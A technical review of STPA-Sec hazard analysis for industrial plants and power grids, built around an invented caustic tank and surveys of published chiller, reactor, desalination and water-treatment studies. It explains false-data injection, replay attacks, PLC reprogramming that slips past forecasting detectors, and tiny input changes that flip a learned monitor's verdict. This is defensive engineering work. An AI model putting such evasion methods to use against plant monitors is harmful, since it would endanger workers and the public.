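# STPA-Sec Analysis of Machine-Learning Controllers and Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Plants and Power Grids

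## STPA-Sec and the industrial systems it is applied to

STPA-Sec is a hazard analysis for control systems that may be attacked. Analysts use it to work out which commands could cause harm in a plant or power grid, how an attacker could cause those commands, and what the design must include to prevent them. It is the security form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues developed to prevent accidents. Few published applications of STPA-Sec include a machine-learning component, although plants now use such components to control processes, detect anomalies and intrusions, and plan maintenance.

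### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two parts of an OT system: the process, which produces the output, and the controller, which keeps that output within specification. In a closed loop, the controller measures the output and adjusts the input accordingly.

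Engineers commonly sort the equipment into levels using the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators (valves, pumps, breakers) are at the bottom. The level above holds the local controllers, chiefly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the actuators. The next level holds the operator displays and supervisory software that staff use to watch a process line, change its targets and answer its alarms. Site-wide systems come next, including the historian, a database of the plant's past readings that engineers usually use to train their models. Business networks are at the top. A power grid has much the same levels spread over a far larger area, where a control centre collects measurements from remote field stations and sends them commands.

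The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from the process control system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state. NIST's list of incidents that operators should prepare for includes interference with safety systems, as well as false information sent to operators to disguise an unauthorised change or provoke a harmful response.

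### Three learned components

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, gives examples of machine learning at each level of the Purdue model.

A learned process controller uses a rule fitted to data to turn sensor readings into commands or targets. According to CISA, some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. CISA and other agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because a model may respond too slowly.

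A learned detector is a model, fitted to plant data, that flags readings, commands or network traffic unlike those it was trained on. Many detectors forecast the next reading from recent ones and raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the forecast and the reported reading, grows too large. The response to an alarm depends on the detector's authority, meaning what it may do without a person: inform, advise, trip, isolate or reconfigure.

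A predictive maintenance model uses historian data to estimate when equipment will fail. CISA's fictional example is an industrial generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Such a model changes what people repair and when, but does not move valves itself.

An engineer can read a PLC's ordinary logic line by line, but a learned component represents the plant's behavior in fitted parameters. CISA points to two consequences: the representation goes out of date when production changes (drift), and staff have trouble diagnosing the model's errors. There is also a security consequence, because someone who can corrupt the training data (poisoning) can change the representation long before the harm appears.

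### An illustrative tank

The following tank is an invented illustration. It comes from no published analysis and corresponds to no real site.

The tank holds caustic solution, which burns skin and eyes. Its cross-section is 2 square metres, so each 10 centimetres of depth is 200 litres. A pump draws solution from the bottom and feeds it to a downstream process. A PLC reads a level sensor every 10 seconds and keeps the level at 1.0 metre. It holds the inlet valve open when the level is below that mark. When the level is at or above the mark, the PLC releases the valve and a spring shuts it.

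The tank overflows at 1.6 m and has two protections against this. At 1.3 m, a high-level alarm sounds on the operator's display, using the same level reading as the PLC. At 1.5 m, an independent float switch closes a separate shut-off valve on the inlet without involving the PLC. The switch and its valve are the tank's SIS.

If the inlet delivers 2 litres per second more than the pump removes, the level climbs 1 millimetre per second, or 1 centimetre between PLC readings. Starting from 1.0 m, it reaches the alarm after 5 minutes, the float switch after 8 minutes 20 seconds and the rim after 10 minutes. The shut-off valve has 100 seconds to close.

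### From failed parts to harmful commands

Older hazard analyses, such as fault trees, treat an accident as a chain of failures in which one broken part leads to another until someone gets hurt. The remedy is to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between the links. Leveson objected in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that this reasoning assumes that the barriers are independent and their failures random, which is highly unlikely in a real system. Software makes the problem worse, because a program can meet its specification every time and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

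*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its sensors and software worked as designed. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to report touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced touchdown signals, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software therefore registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

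STPA therefore starts by examining how the process is controlled. A controller issues commands based on its process model, which the field describes as the controller's beliefs about the state of the process. For a PLC, these beliefs are just the stored values its program acts on. When the process model doesn't match the actual process, harm can result even if nothing has broken.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. STPA is their own method, and the number of scenarios alone does not show how many of the extra ones mattered.

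### The four steps on the tank

In the first step the owners name their losses, the outcomes they will not accept. For the tank:

- L-1: Caustic solution injures someone.
- L-2: Caustic solution reaches soil or drains outside the plant.
- L-3: Equipment suffers damage, for instance a pump that runs dry.
- L-4: The process downstream stops.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas point out that a nuclear plant's engineers can control whether radioactive material gets out but not the wind around the plant, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the tank's owners can control its level but not who walks past. The analyst describes each hazard as a state of the whole system, without naming a faulty part or using the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular.

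- H-1: The level reaches 1.6 m and solution comes over the rim [L-1, L-2, L-4].
- H-2: The tank holds too little solution to feed the process [L-3, L-4].
- H-3: Solution can flow into pipework that a maintenance crew has opened [L-1].

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a first constraint, such as "the level must stay below 1.6 m". A second kind of constraint applies when the first has failed. For example, if the tank overflows, the plant must detect it, contain the liquid and keep people away.

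The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which feedback each controller receives. Controllers with more authority are drawn higher, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In the tank's diagram, the operator is above the PLC, and the PLC is above the valve and the liquid. The float switch has its own line to the shut-off valve. The diagram should also include a maintenance planner, who decides when a crew works on the equipment. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the message arrives, that it is true or that anyone obeys it.

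Drawing the diagram can already expose a weakness. Here the operator's level display, the alarm and the PLC all hang on one sensor.

In the third step, the analyst looks for the contexts in which each command would create a hazard by being withheld, given, mistimed, or held too long or too briefly. Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four types are provably complete. For the tank, this step yields fifteen unsafe control actions (UCAs).

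| Command | Withheld when | Given when | Mistimed | Held too long or too briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC: hold inlet open | UCA-1: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2] | UCA-2: a crew has the inlet pipe open [H-3] | UCA-3: comes after the level has dropped too low for the pump [H-2] | UCA-4: continues after the level has passed 1.0 m [H-1] |
| Operator: close inlet by hand | UCA-5: level is above 1.3 m and rising [H-1] | UCA-6: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2] | UCA-7: comes too late to stop the level short of 1.6 m [H-1] | UCA-8: ends while the level is still above 1.3 m [H-1] |
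| Float switch: close shut-off valve | UCA-9: level has reached 1.5 m [H-1] | UCA-10: level is normal [H-2] | UCA-11: comes too late for the valve to shut before 1.6 m [H-1] | UCA-12: ends while the level is still above 1.5 m [H-1] |
| Planner: order work on the inlet valve | UCA-13: valve no longer shuts fully [H-1] | UCA-14: solution is still flowing in the pipe [H-3] | UCA-15: comes after the valve has jammed open [H-1] | Does not apply: the order has no duration |

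UCA-10 is a nuisance trip, an automatic shutdown when nothing is wrong. It is in the table because a starved process also counts as a loss.

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The context must describe the actual state of the plant. "The PLC holds the inlet open when it wrongly registers a low level" is a common mistake, because the wrong reading is a cause, and causes belong in step four. A safeguard does not remove an entry from the list. UCA-4 stays even though the float switch should catch it, because the analysis assumes the worst case and the switch may fail.

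The maintenance row shows why it helps to go through all four types. In its generator example, CISA names only one risk from a faulty prediction, that the owner replaces equipment too early. An analyst who also considers a maintenance order that is never issued finds UCA-13, in which nobody repairs a worn valve.

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each entry could come about. In a loss scenario, the controller either issues an unsafe command or issues a safe one that fails to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command: it breaks down, its rule is flawed, another controller gives it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. Drift in a learned component fits the second reason, since they count rules that become inadequate over time as flawed.

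In one scenario for UCA-4, the true level is 1.0 m, but an attacker replaces the sensor's reports with a constant 0.95 m. This is false-data injection, in which an attacker replaces true readings or commands with chosen false ones. When the false values are earlier genuine readings, the attack is called a replay. The PLC's process model now has a level below target, so the PLC keeps the inlet open. The operator's display also shows 0.95 m, and the alarm at 1.3 m does not sound because it uses the same reading. Only the float switch still responds to the real liquid, and at the filling rate above it acts after a little over eight minutes, or about fifty PLC readings.

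A security constraint is a requirement that blocks such a scenario. One possible constraint is that the PLC must close the inlet if the reported level does not rise while more solution is flowing in than out. This check needs two flow meters and would catch the frozen reading, but not a false reading that changes as a normal tank's would. Another possible constraint is that the alarm must take its reading from a second sensor.

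In the second kind of scenario, the PLC correctly releases the valve but the valve stays open, because it has jammed or because someone has forged an "open" command downstream of the PLC. Novices often get stuck building scenarios, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure. It gives scenarios a fixed structure, as unsafe control actions already have, so that reviewers can find the gaps.

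### What intent changes

On paper, STPA-Sec changes STPA very little. Leveson and Thomas keep the second and third steps as they are for accidents. In the fourth, wherever the analyst has traced a cause to feedback, a command or a control rule, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have produced it, for instance by injecting, spoofing, tampering with or intercepting the signal. *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems* (Khan, 2019) sorts the malicious actions into four groups: false or altered commands, false or altered feedback, equipment knocked out of service, and messages delayed or dropped. In the tank example, a spring shuts the inlet, so an attacker who only blocks the PLC's command starves the process (H-2). To make the tank overflow, the attacker has to supply a false command or false feedback.

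The larger change concerns probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the level sensor freezes on one day in a thousand and the float switch sticks equally often. If the faults are independent, they coincide on one day in a million, and an owner might reasonably accept that risk. But multiplying the probabilities is not valid when an attacker can reach both devices, because the attacker can cause both faults at once and choose the worst moment, such as when a crew is standing beside the tank.

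Khan goes further and assumes that the system is already compromised. At this stage he sets aside how the intruder got in and focuses on limiting the harm the intruder can cause. In his example, a fire sprinkler's controller receives malicious feedback and starts the water too late. He responds by adding a requirement for a fire extinguisher, which isn't connected to any network, along with staff to maintain it and managers to make sure they do.

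Working backwards from the loss distinguishes STPA-Sec from most security analysis. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) moved attention away from threats as the immediate cause of losses and towards the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. The tank's four losses and three hazards will be much the same in ten years, whereas a list of attackers and their techniques would be out of date within months. A constraint on the level also holds whoever causes the false reading and however they do it, even if the attacker is an insider or uses a technique nobody has yet described.

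Starting from losses lets a team rank its findings by how bad the outcome would be, but not by how easily an attacker could carry out each scenario. Someone still has to find out which wires and accounts an outsider can reach before the owner spends money.

The more serious criticism is that adding one question to STPA is not enough. In *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) report earlier users' complaints that the method gives little guidance on deliberate scenarios, omits data exchanges that are not directly part of process control, and does not cover confidentiality. Their extension replaces the diagram of commands and feedback with a diagram of data flows. Confidentiality becomes more important once a historian gathers the whole plant's readings in one place, because, as CISA warns, an attacker can use such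 a store to design a more targeted physical effect.

The complaint about data exchanges matters most for learned components. When readings from the historian are used to train a model, nothing moves in the plant, and the transfer is neither a command nor feedback in the ordinary sense. Leveson and Thomas allow a third type of arrow in the control structure, for other information, so the diagram can include the training data. But in step three the analyst examines only commands, and in step four the analyst reaches the training data only by tracing a wrong process model back to the data it was learned from.

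## What published analyses of plants and grids have covered

Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, found no detailed published application of STPA-Sec to an industrial control system. The worked cases they found explained attacks after the event, including Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iran's nuclear facilities. Ivo Friedberg and colleagues had already applied STPA-SafeSec, a variant of the method, to a power-grid case in 2017. Several teams have now analysed plants before any incident, but each examined only a handful of commands in detail and outlined the rest of the plant.

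### Commands that damage equipment

Khan and Madnick analyzed a chiller plant, which makes the cold water that cools a site's buildings. The plant has six steam-driven chillers and eight electric ones, and shares its premises with a 21-megawatt gas turbine. The analysis lists two losses, damage to critical equipment and failure to supply chilled water. It does not list injury, and the analyst looks only for hazards that lead to a listed loss, so hazards that could only injure people would be left out.

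Their control structure runs from regulators and company leadership down through managers and plant engineers to the operators. The distributed control system, which is the plant-wide supervisory software, sits below the operators, and the PLCs sit below that. A chiller's PLC sends a speed command to the variable frequency drive that runs the motor of the compressor, which pumps refrigerant around the chiller.

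Khan and Madnick list ten unsafe control actions for a single command, "increase compressor speed". For example, the PLC may speed up the compressor before the lubricating oil has reached the right temperature and pressure, and friction can then destroy the machine within minutes. The PLC may also speed up a motor that is already overheated and burn it out.

They trace the causes of only one of the ten. A compressor motor has critical speeds at which it resonates and damages its bearings and shaft, so engineers program the drive to skip them. The unsafe action is the PLC's failure to increase the speed when the motor is running at a critical speed. In this plant, the drive accepts changes to its list of critical speeds over the network. Someone who alters the list can leave the motor resonating even though the PLC works as designed, and a falsified display would hide this from the operator.

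Khan and Madnick set constraints that require a drive that refuses such changes over the network, and a hardware device that lets monitoring data out to the vendor but nothing back in. They also want the operator to have a speed reading from outside the control network, such as a camera pointed at a separate gauge, along with a printed list of critical speeds and an instruction to shut down if the readings disagree. The gauge and the list help only if the operator looks at them. Khan and Madnick trace the weakness to the managers who allowed this type of drive.

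Stopping a machine can be unsafe. Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues (2025), in *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project*, analysed the command "Engine STOP" for MARVEL, a small test reactor that Idaho National Laboratory is designing. Engine control units are to command four Stirling engines, which will draw off the reactor's heat and turn it into electricity. The team found six unsafe control actions and developed three into scenarios. If an engine keeps running without enough cooling water, it suffers damage. If it keeps running after the reactor has shut down, it can overcool the reactor and shock its components. If it stops while the reactor is running, the reactor loses cooling and trips on high temperature.

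A rule such as "when in doubt, stop the engine" would therefore prevent two of these outcomes and cause the third. The illustrative tank's inlet valve springs shut, which at least rules out an overflow, but this engine has no comparable default state. The control unit also relies on one combined flow and temperature sensor to protect the engine, so a false reading could cause either error. Eggers and colleagues propose engineering changes and information-security measures but leave testing them to later work. The reactor's operating procedures do not exist yet, so the findings can still shape them.

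### Network parts in the diagram

STPA-SafeSec supplements the diagram of commands and feedback with a second one, the component layer, in which the analyst maps each command and reading to the equipment that handles it, such as switches and screens. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, used STPA-SafeSec on a nuclear plant's condensate system, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. Their testbed couples a real tank, pump, valve and PLC to a simulated reactor. The PLC runs the pump to raise the water level and opens the valve to lower it.

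Shin and colleagues considered only one loss, an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The condensate system cannot affect the control rods, so they left out the more serious case in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should. They also left out confidentiality, reasoning that a data leak does not directly endanger the plant. Yu and colleagues had already criticized STPA-Sec itself for omitting confidentiality.

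The team lists eleven "hazardous control actions", but most of the entries name a cause, such as a change in water level "due to modification of the set-point". Leveson and Thomas keep causes for step four because an analyst who starts from known causes leaves out any command whose cause nobody has thought of.

Shin and colleagues arrange their scenarios as a tree. At the top, the reactor trips to protect the turbine because the condenser holds too much water. One level down, the valve fails to open, and below that, someone has issued an illegal command to close it. They then assign four kinds of security measure, none of which may interrupt the plant's operation: computer monitoring, network monitoring, access control and encryption. They match only access control to the illegal command, so no other measure stops an intruder who defeats it. All four protect data, and none acts on the water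 as the tank's float switch does.

### Simulated consequences

*Thinking in Systems, Sifting Through Simulations* (Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues, 2023) uses STPA-Sec/S, in which the analyst turns the control structure into a simulation. The aim is to show an owner how much harm each unsafe command would do and how long anyone would have to react, which a table of unsafe commands does not show. The paper reviews earlier uses of STPA-Sec, including on a drone, a refuelling aircraft and the controls of a small electrical grid. Its own case is a hypothetical desalination plant, where a high-pressure pump forces seawater through membranes that hold back the salt.

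Each sensor, controller and valve becomes an equation, and so does any interference with the signals between them. In simplified notation, the controller receives

reported(t) = a + b × true(t + d)

When a = 0, b = 1 and d = 0, the controller receives the true reading. When a = 0.95 and b = 0, the PLC in the example tank receives a constant 0.95 m. When b = 1 and d is negative, the controller receives an earlier real reading, as in a replay. The same formula covers commands that never arrive (a and b both zero) or arrive late, so an analyst can convert much of the unsafe-control-action table into simulation settings.

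Simone and colleagues ran two scenarios 250 times each over a simulated week, with random start and end times. In one, the controller receives a false reading of maximum pressure and slows the pump to protect the membranes. Output falls, and once the water becomes too salty, a valve keeps it out of the storage tank. Median production was 55% of normal, but almost no salty water reached storage.

In the other scenario, the salinity reading repeats its last genuine value while false commands slow the pump. The valve stays open because its controller still receives a reading that indicates good water. The median run kept 71% of production, but the team's index of water quality fell by 25%, and by more than 35% in the worst run. An owner who counted only lost output would rank the two scenarios in the wrong order. The valve protected water quality in the pressure scenario but failed here because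 it depended on the falsified reading, so requiring an independent salinity sensor would be the obvious constraint.

The team also concludes that operators would have to end an attack within about 1,000 minutes to keep 90% of a week's production. That result needed no simulation, since a week has 10,080 minutes and a plant that stops for a tenth of them loses a tenth of its output. The model is more useful for partial effects such as salinity.

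Operators are harder to simulate. In *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems*, Simone, Bortolini and colleagues (2025) put real operators in front of an experimental rig in Ancona, Italy, that uses water and air to imitate gas extraction. An industrial controller sets three valves by applying a fixed formula to the sensor readings. The team defined three unsafe control actions and staged two scenarios. In the first, a false low level reading leads the controller to close the water outlet, and the tank fills. In the second, a false low pressure reading leads it to close the air outlet, and pressure builds.

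Operators wore motion sensors so the team could measure how long they spent at each part of the rig. If the rig reached a dangerous state, it shut itself down and a digital model simulated the rest of the run. Operators with more than a year's experience on the rig noticed the false level after 262 seconds on average, compared with 434 seconds for novices. For the false pressure, the averages were 238 and 289 seconds. After noticing, both groups took about the same time to restore the plant.

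The false-level case closely resembles the illustrative tank's scenario, in which the liquid reaches the rim after 600 seconds. The slowest detection time among novices was 709 seconds. The plants differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests why an owner would not rely on an operator alone.

Some of the Ancona statistics look stronger than they are. The difference in detection time for the false level has a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁰, but the team computed it from 500 simulated runs assembled by resampling recorded sessions. More draws would make the p-value smaller without adding any operators. The averages are informative, but the p-values provide little evidence about operators in general.

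Most analysts consider unsafe control actions one at a time, although an attacker could combine them. Maccarone, Hahn and Rowland of Sandia National Laboratories studied combinations in *Using the Information Harm Triangle to Model Sequences of Unsafe Control Actions* (2023). They assume that a cyberattack can directly harm only data, and that this harm leads to physical harm through an unsafe control action. They draw the two kinds of harm as perpendicular sides of a triangle because a plant can limit each independently.

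An earlier case concerned the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure. Its heaters stay on past the target pressure while the operators see false normal readings. One defence stops an intruder from recording the data needed to fake the readings convincingly. The other is a relief valve, which still works if the first defence fails.

For the 2023 paper, the team connected emulated PLCs to a reactor simulator and tracked the pressure in a steam generator, which is normally 6.4 megapascals. Unnecessarily slowing a coolant pump brought the pressure to zero in 1,360 seconds, while freezing the steam throttle lowered it only to 5.6 megapascals. When both actions began together, the pressure took 1,412 seconds to reach zero. When the throttle froze 15 minutes after the pump command, the pressure reached zero about seven minutes after the freeze.

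Maccarone and colleagues stress that the pressure fell much faster in those last minutes than when both commands began together. However, in the staggered run the pressure reached zero 1,360 seconds after the pump command, just as it did with the pump command alone. The frozen throttle does not seem to have hastened the collapse, so on these figures the pump command deserves protection first.

### Learned components in these analyses

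| Plant | Commands examined | Unsafe control actions | How far the team took them | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plant (2020) | Increase compressor speed | 10 | Three scenarios for one action, with constraints | Possibly one, an advisory system; no unsafe actions written for it |
| Nuclear condensate testbed (2021) | Valve and pump signals, including changes to targets and readings | 11 | Scenario tree and four kinds of security measure | None |
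| Desalination plant, hypothetical (2023) | Speed of the high-pressure pump | Four types for each of three signals | Two scenarios, simulated 250 times each | None |
| Reactor simulator (2023) | Coolant pump speed, steam throttle | 2 | Simulated alone, together and in sequence | None |
| Gas-extraction rig (2025) | Positions of three valves | 3 | Two scenarios with real operators | None |
| MARVEL microreactor (2025) | Stop engine | 6 | Scenarios for three actions, with proposed treatments | None in the engine controls |

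The possible exception is the chiller plant's energy management system, which a contractor supplies. It combines plant data with weather, fuel prices and electricity-market data, and uses what Khan and Madnick call "predictive analytics" to recommend efficient operating points. They do not describe how it makes predictions. They assign it one responsibility, to keep its recommendations within the generator's limits, and one command, to recommend how to run the turbine.

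For example, an analyst could extend their work with an entry in which the energy management system recommends running too few chillers before a hot afternoon, so the load exceeds the running chillers' capacity. A false weather forecast would be enough to cause this, and whoever supplied it would not need to touch the plant's own network. The system can only advise, so the operator would still have to accept the recommendation. A constraint could require the operator to compare the recommended cooling capacity with the trend in the chilled water's temperature, which does not depend on the forecast.

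### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

These studies are narrow in scope because the method takes a lot of work. The process model for Khan and Madnick's chiller PLC has eight variables, whose possible states combine in 384 ways for each command. The published analysis lists ten unsafe control actions for one command and gives scenarios for only one of those actions. Shin and colleagues, who favour STPA-SafeSec, concede that it is more complicated than other methods and not user-friendly.

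Software could take over some of the work, but Eggers and colleagues had trouble finding a suitable tool. They tried to keep the hazards, requirements and simulations for MARVEL in one engineering tool, but it could not connect properly to their simulation software, so they moved to another platform. Simulation also adds work. The desalination team says that running every scenario would take too long for a complex system, and it offers no procedure for choosing which ones to run.

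The results also depend on who does the analysis. One of the chiller's ten entries appears to be reversed, since it treats the PLC as unsafe if it does not speed up the compressor when the water is already colder than its target. Shin and colleagues recommend that only people who have worked through the earlier steps define the scenarios. Thomas's fixed structure for scenarios should make the results depend less on the analyst. Simulation can also catch some errors, and here it would show that not speeding up the compressor does no harm when the water is already too cold. But analysts build the simulation from their own control structure, so it will also lack any controller they left out of that structure.

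The objection that matters most to engineers is that the method produces no probabilities. Nuclear plants especially base much of their safety case on probabilistic assessment. Researchers have tried to add numbers to STPA and related methods with fuzzy logic, event trees and Bayesian networks. According to the literature review in the Ancona paper, most of these attempts still depend on expert estimates.

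In their simulations, the desalination and Ancona teams assume that the attack has succeeded and calculate the damage, or the time operators need to notice it. An owner can use those figures to decide how fast a barrier must act. The figures do not include an estimate of how often attacks will occur, and the desalination results also depend on how long the team assumed an attack would last.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) applies the logic of probabilistic assessment without the probabilities. Its method, HAZCADS, inserts unsafe control actions into a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events, called cut sets, that lead to a given failure. For a notional reactor feedwater system, the ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, all of them hardware failures. Adding the unsafe control actions raised the total to 256,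 of which 100 consisted only of unsafe control actions.

Williams and Clark also found that 8 of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, and they suggest that owners spend their limited security budget on the other 10. That advice is sound for loss of feedwater, the only hazard they examined. However, an intruder may be able to use a component that cannot stop the feedwater to reach one that can, and the cut sets do not include such routes.

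## Where to place a learned detector in the control structure

A learned detector has no fixed place in a control structure. The same fitted model can put an alarm on a screen, close a valve, correct the value a PLC acts on, or block the PLC's commands, and each arrangement produces different unsafe control actions. The plant and grid analyses described above give little help with the choice, because none of them included a learned detector in its control structure. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) comes closest. It takes control flaws from a security-extended STPA of a sodium test facility, designs nine disturbances from them, and tests eleven detectors on those disturbances.

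To see the differences, suppose the owners of the illustrative tank fit a model to a year of historian data. The pump normally removes 2 litres per second and the open inlet delivers 4, so between PLC readings the level rises 1 centimetre with the inlet open and falls 1 centimetre with it shut. The model uses the reported level, the command to the inlet valve and the pump's on/off state to forecast the next level, then calculates the residual. The commands belong among the inputs because models using both commands and readings outperformed models that forecast from past readings alone in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016).

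### Four places for one model

The simplest arrangement uses the detector as feedback to the operator. The detector takes in the level, the valve command and the pump's state and shows an alarm on the display, and the operator decides whether to close the inlet by hand. The detector issues no command, so it has no row in the step-three table. Its errors appear in step four as new causes of unsafe control actions already listed for the operator. After a false alarm, the operator may close the inlet while the process needs solution (UCA-6). If the detector misses a real problem, the operator may leave the inlet open as the level rises (UCA-5), and may do so more confidently than without the detector, because the lack of an alarm seems to confirm that nothing is wrong.

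*From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives guidelines for drawing control structures of machine-learning systems. It describes a human controller's mental model as including beliefs about the automatic controllers as well as the process. For the tank, one such belief is that the detector is running. The diagram needs a feedback arrow to support this belief, such as one for a status light, because otherwise the alarm list is empty both when the detector has crashed and when the tank is healthy.

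The owners could instead make the detector a controller by adding a motorised valve further up the inlet pipe, which the detector closes when the residual grows too large. The detector's inputs stay the same, but the operator is now only notified. When the detector only provides feedback, a crude false reading helps the defenders by setting off the alarm. When it commands a valve, the same reading cuts off the process's supply, so the attacker doesn't need to imitate the tank's normal behaviour. The PLC's process model does not include the new valve, so the PLC will hold its own inlet valve open against a closed pipe, and solution will flow again as soon as somebody reopens the motorised valve.

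A detector can also form part of another controller's process model. In this placement, the PLC receives the detector's output, discards any reading too far from the forecast, and acts on the forecast instead. This would keep the PLC from acting on the frozen reading of 0.95 m. The placement again adds no new command, but it adds a new cause to the PLC's own entries.

Suppose the pump wears until it removes only 1.8 litres per second, and a splash produces one odd reading that makes the PLC switch to the forecast. Each forecast now starts from the previous one, so the sensor no longer corrects it. The forecast level stays around 1.0 m while the true level rises by an average of 1 millimetre per reading. Even without an attack, the true level reaches the float switch after about 83 minutes. If the display and the high-level alarm take their value from the PLC, the operator sees 1.0 m throughout.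 Constraints could require the display to show the sensor's reading next to the forecast, and let the PLC run on a forecast for only a few minutes.

Finally, the detector can sit between the PLC and the inlet valve and monitor commands instead of sensors. It receives the PLC's "hold open" command, along with the context needed to judge it, and either passes or blocks the command. If it blocks the command, the spring shuts the valve. This placement suits UCA-2, in which the PLC opens the inlet while a crew has the pipe open. The level reading is accurate and normal at that moment, so a detector that compares levels with forecasts would not flag it. A monitor that also receives the list of maintenance permits can block the command.

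The two arrangements with commands of their own add these entries to the tank's table:

| Command | Withheld when | Given when | Mistimed | Held too long or too briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: close its own inlet valve | UCA-16: level is above 1.3 m and rising [H-1] | UCA-17: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2] | UCA-18: comes too late to stop the level short of 1.6 m [H-1] | UCA-19: continues after the level has dropped too low for the pump [H-2] |
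| Monitor: block the PLC's open command | UCA-20: a crew has the inlet pipe open [H-3] | UCA-21: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2] | UCA-22: comes after solution has entered the open pipe [H-3] | UCA-23: ends while the crew still has the pipe open [H-3] |

A table like this can also help train the monitor. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and pumps insulin. They used a control-theoretic hazard analysis to write twelve rules, for instance that increasing insulin is unsafe when glucose is below target and falling. During training, they penalised the model whenever its output disagreed with the rules.

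The monitors were scored in two simulators by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed hazards and false alarms. The rules alone scored 0.73 and 0.56, a simple neural network 0.89 and 0.71, and the same network trained with the rules 0.91 and 0.82. Training a more complex network with the rules made it slightly less accurate but better at handling disturbed inputs. In one example, a minute change to the monitor's inputs turned a verdict of "unsafe" at 93% confidence into "safe" at almost 100%.

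*Hide and Seek* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2019) shows why a plant may need a command monitor even if it already has a detector that forecasts readings. On a water-treatment testbed, the researchers changed a PLC's program so that it opened the inlet valve of a tank already at its upper mark while reporting to the control room that the valve was shut. The forecasting detector received the real command and the real level but raised no alarm, because an open valve should make the level rise. A redundant controller caught the fault. It was a software copy of the PLC's logic that computed what the PLC should have commanded, and it involved no learning. For a PLC as simple as the tank's, such a copy would be enough as the monitor. A learned monitor makes more sense where the controller's logic is too complicated to copy.

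### Where the detector's readings come from

An arrow labelled "level" from the tank to the detector omits most of what matters to an attacker. The analyst should trace each input back, device by device, to the instrument that produced it. If the tank's detector runs on historian data, the level passes from the sensor through the PLC, the supervisory software and the historian before it reaches the detector. The valve command and the pump's state also come from the PLC.

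One false value between the sensor and the PLC therefore misleads the PLC, the operator and the detector. The only remaining evidence available to the detector is that the reported level stays constant while the inlet is open. Anyone who can change the PLC's program controls all three inputs and can make them agree.

A historian also holds an incomplete record of the process. *ProvICS* (2026) describes an architecture in which it stores only the values that the supervisory software polls. In *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that more than 95% of the messages carrying process values on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, passed between controllers without reaching the supervisory level. An intruder could replay normal values to the historian while the controllers exchange manipulated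 ones.

Sheng and colleagues recover the missing values by decoding a mirrored copy of the network traffic. Unlike more frequent historian polling, this puts no extra load on the controllers. Across four attack scenarios, adding the recovered values raised existing detectors' F1 scores by up to 0.84. The method needs unencrypted messages with a stable layout. It recovers only what the devices transmit, so it would not expose a PLC that sends the same false value to everyone.

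An earlier experiment on the same testbed isolated the effect of the data source. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, ran the same physical rules inside the PLCs and on a separate computer that read the historian. One rule, for example, was that a tank's level must change in line with its inflow and outflow. Of the 31 attacks that outside teams launched in 2017, the rules in the PLCs detected 21 and the rules on historian data detected 24.

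The three additional detections were all attacks on the historian's own records, which the PLCs never receive. Both versions missed the four attacks on the remote input/output modules, which connect the sensors to the PLCs. During these attacks, which lasted only seconds, the PLCs kept the last values they had received and passed them on to the historian, so both sets of rules checked the same stale numbers. The rules were not learned, but a learned detector would have received the same numbers.

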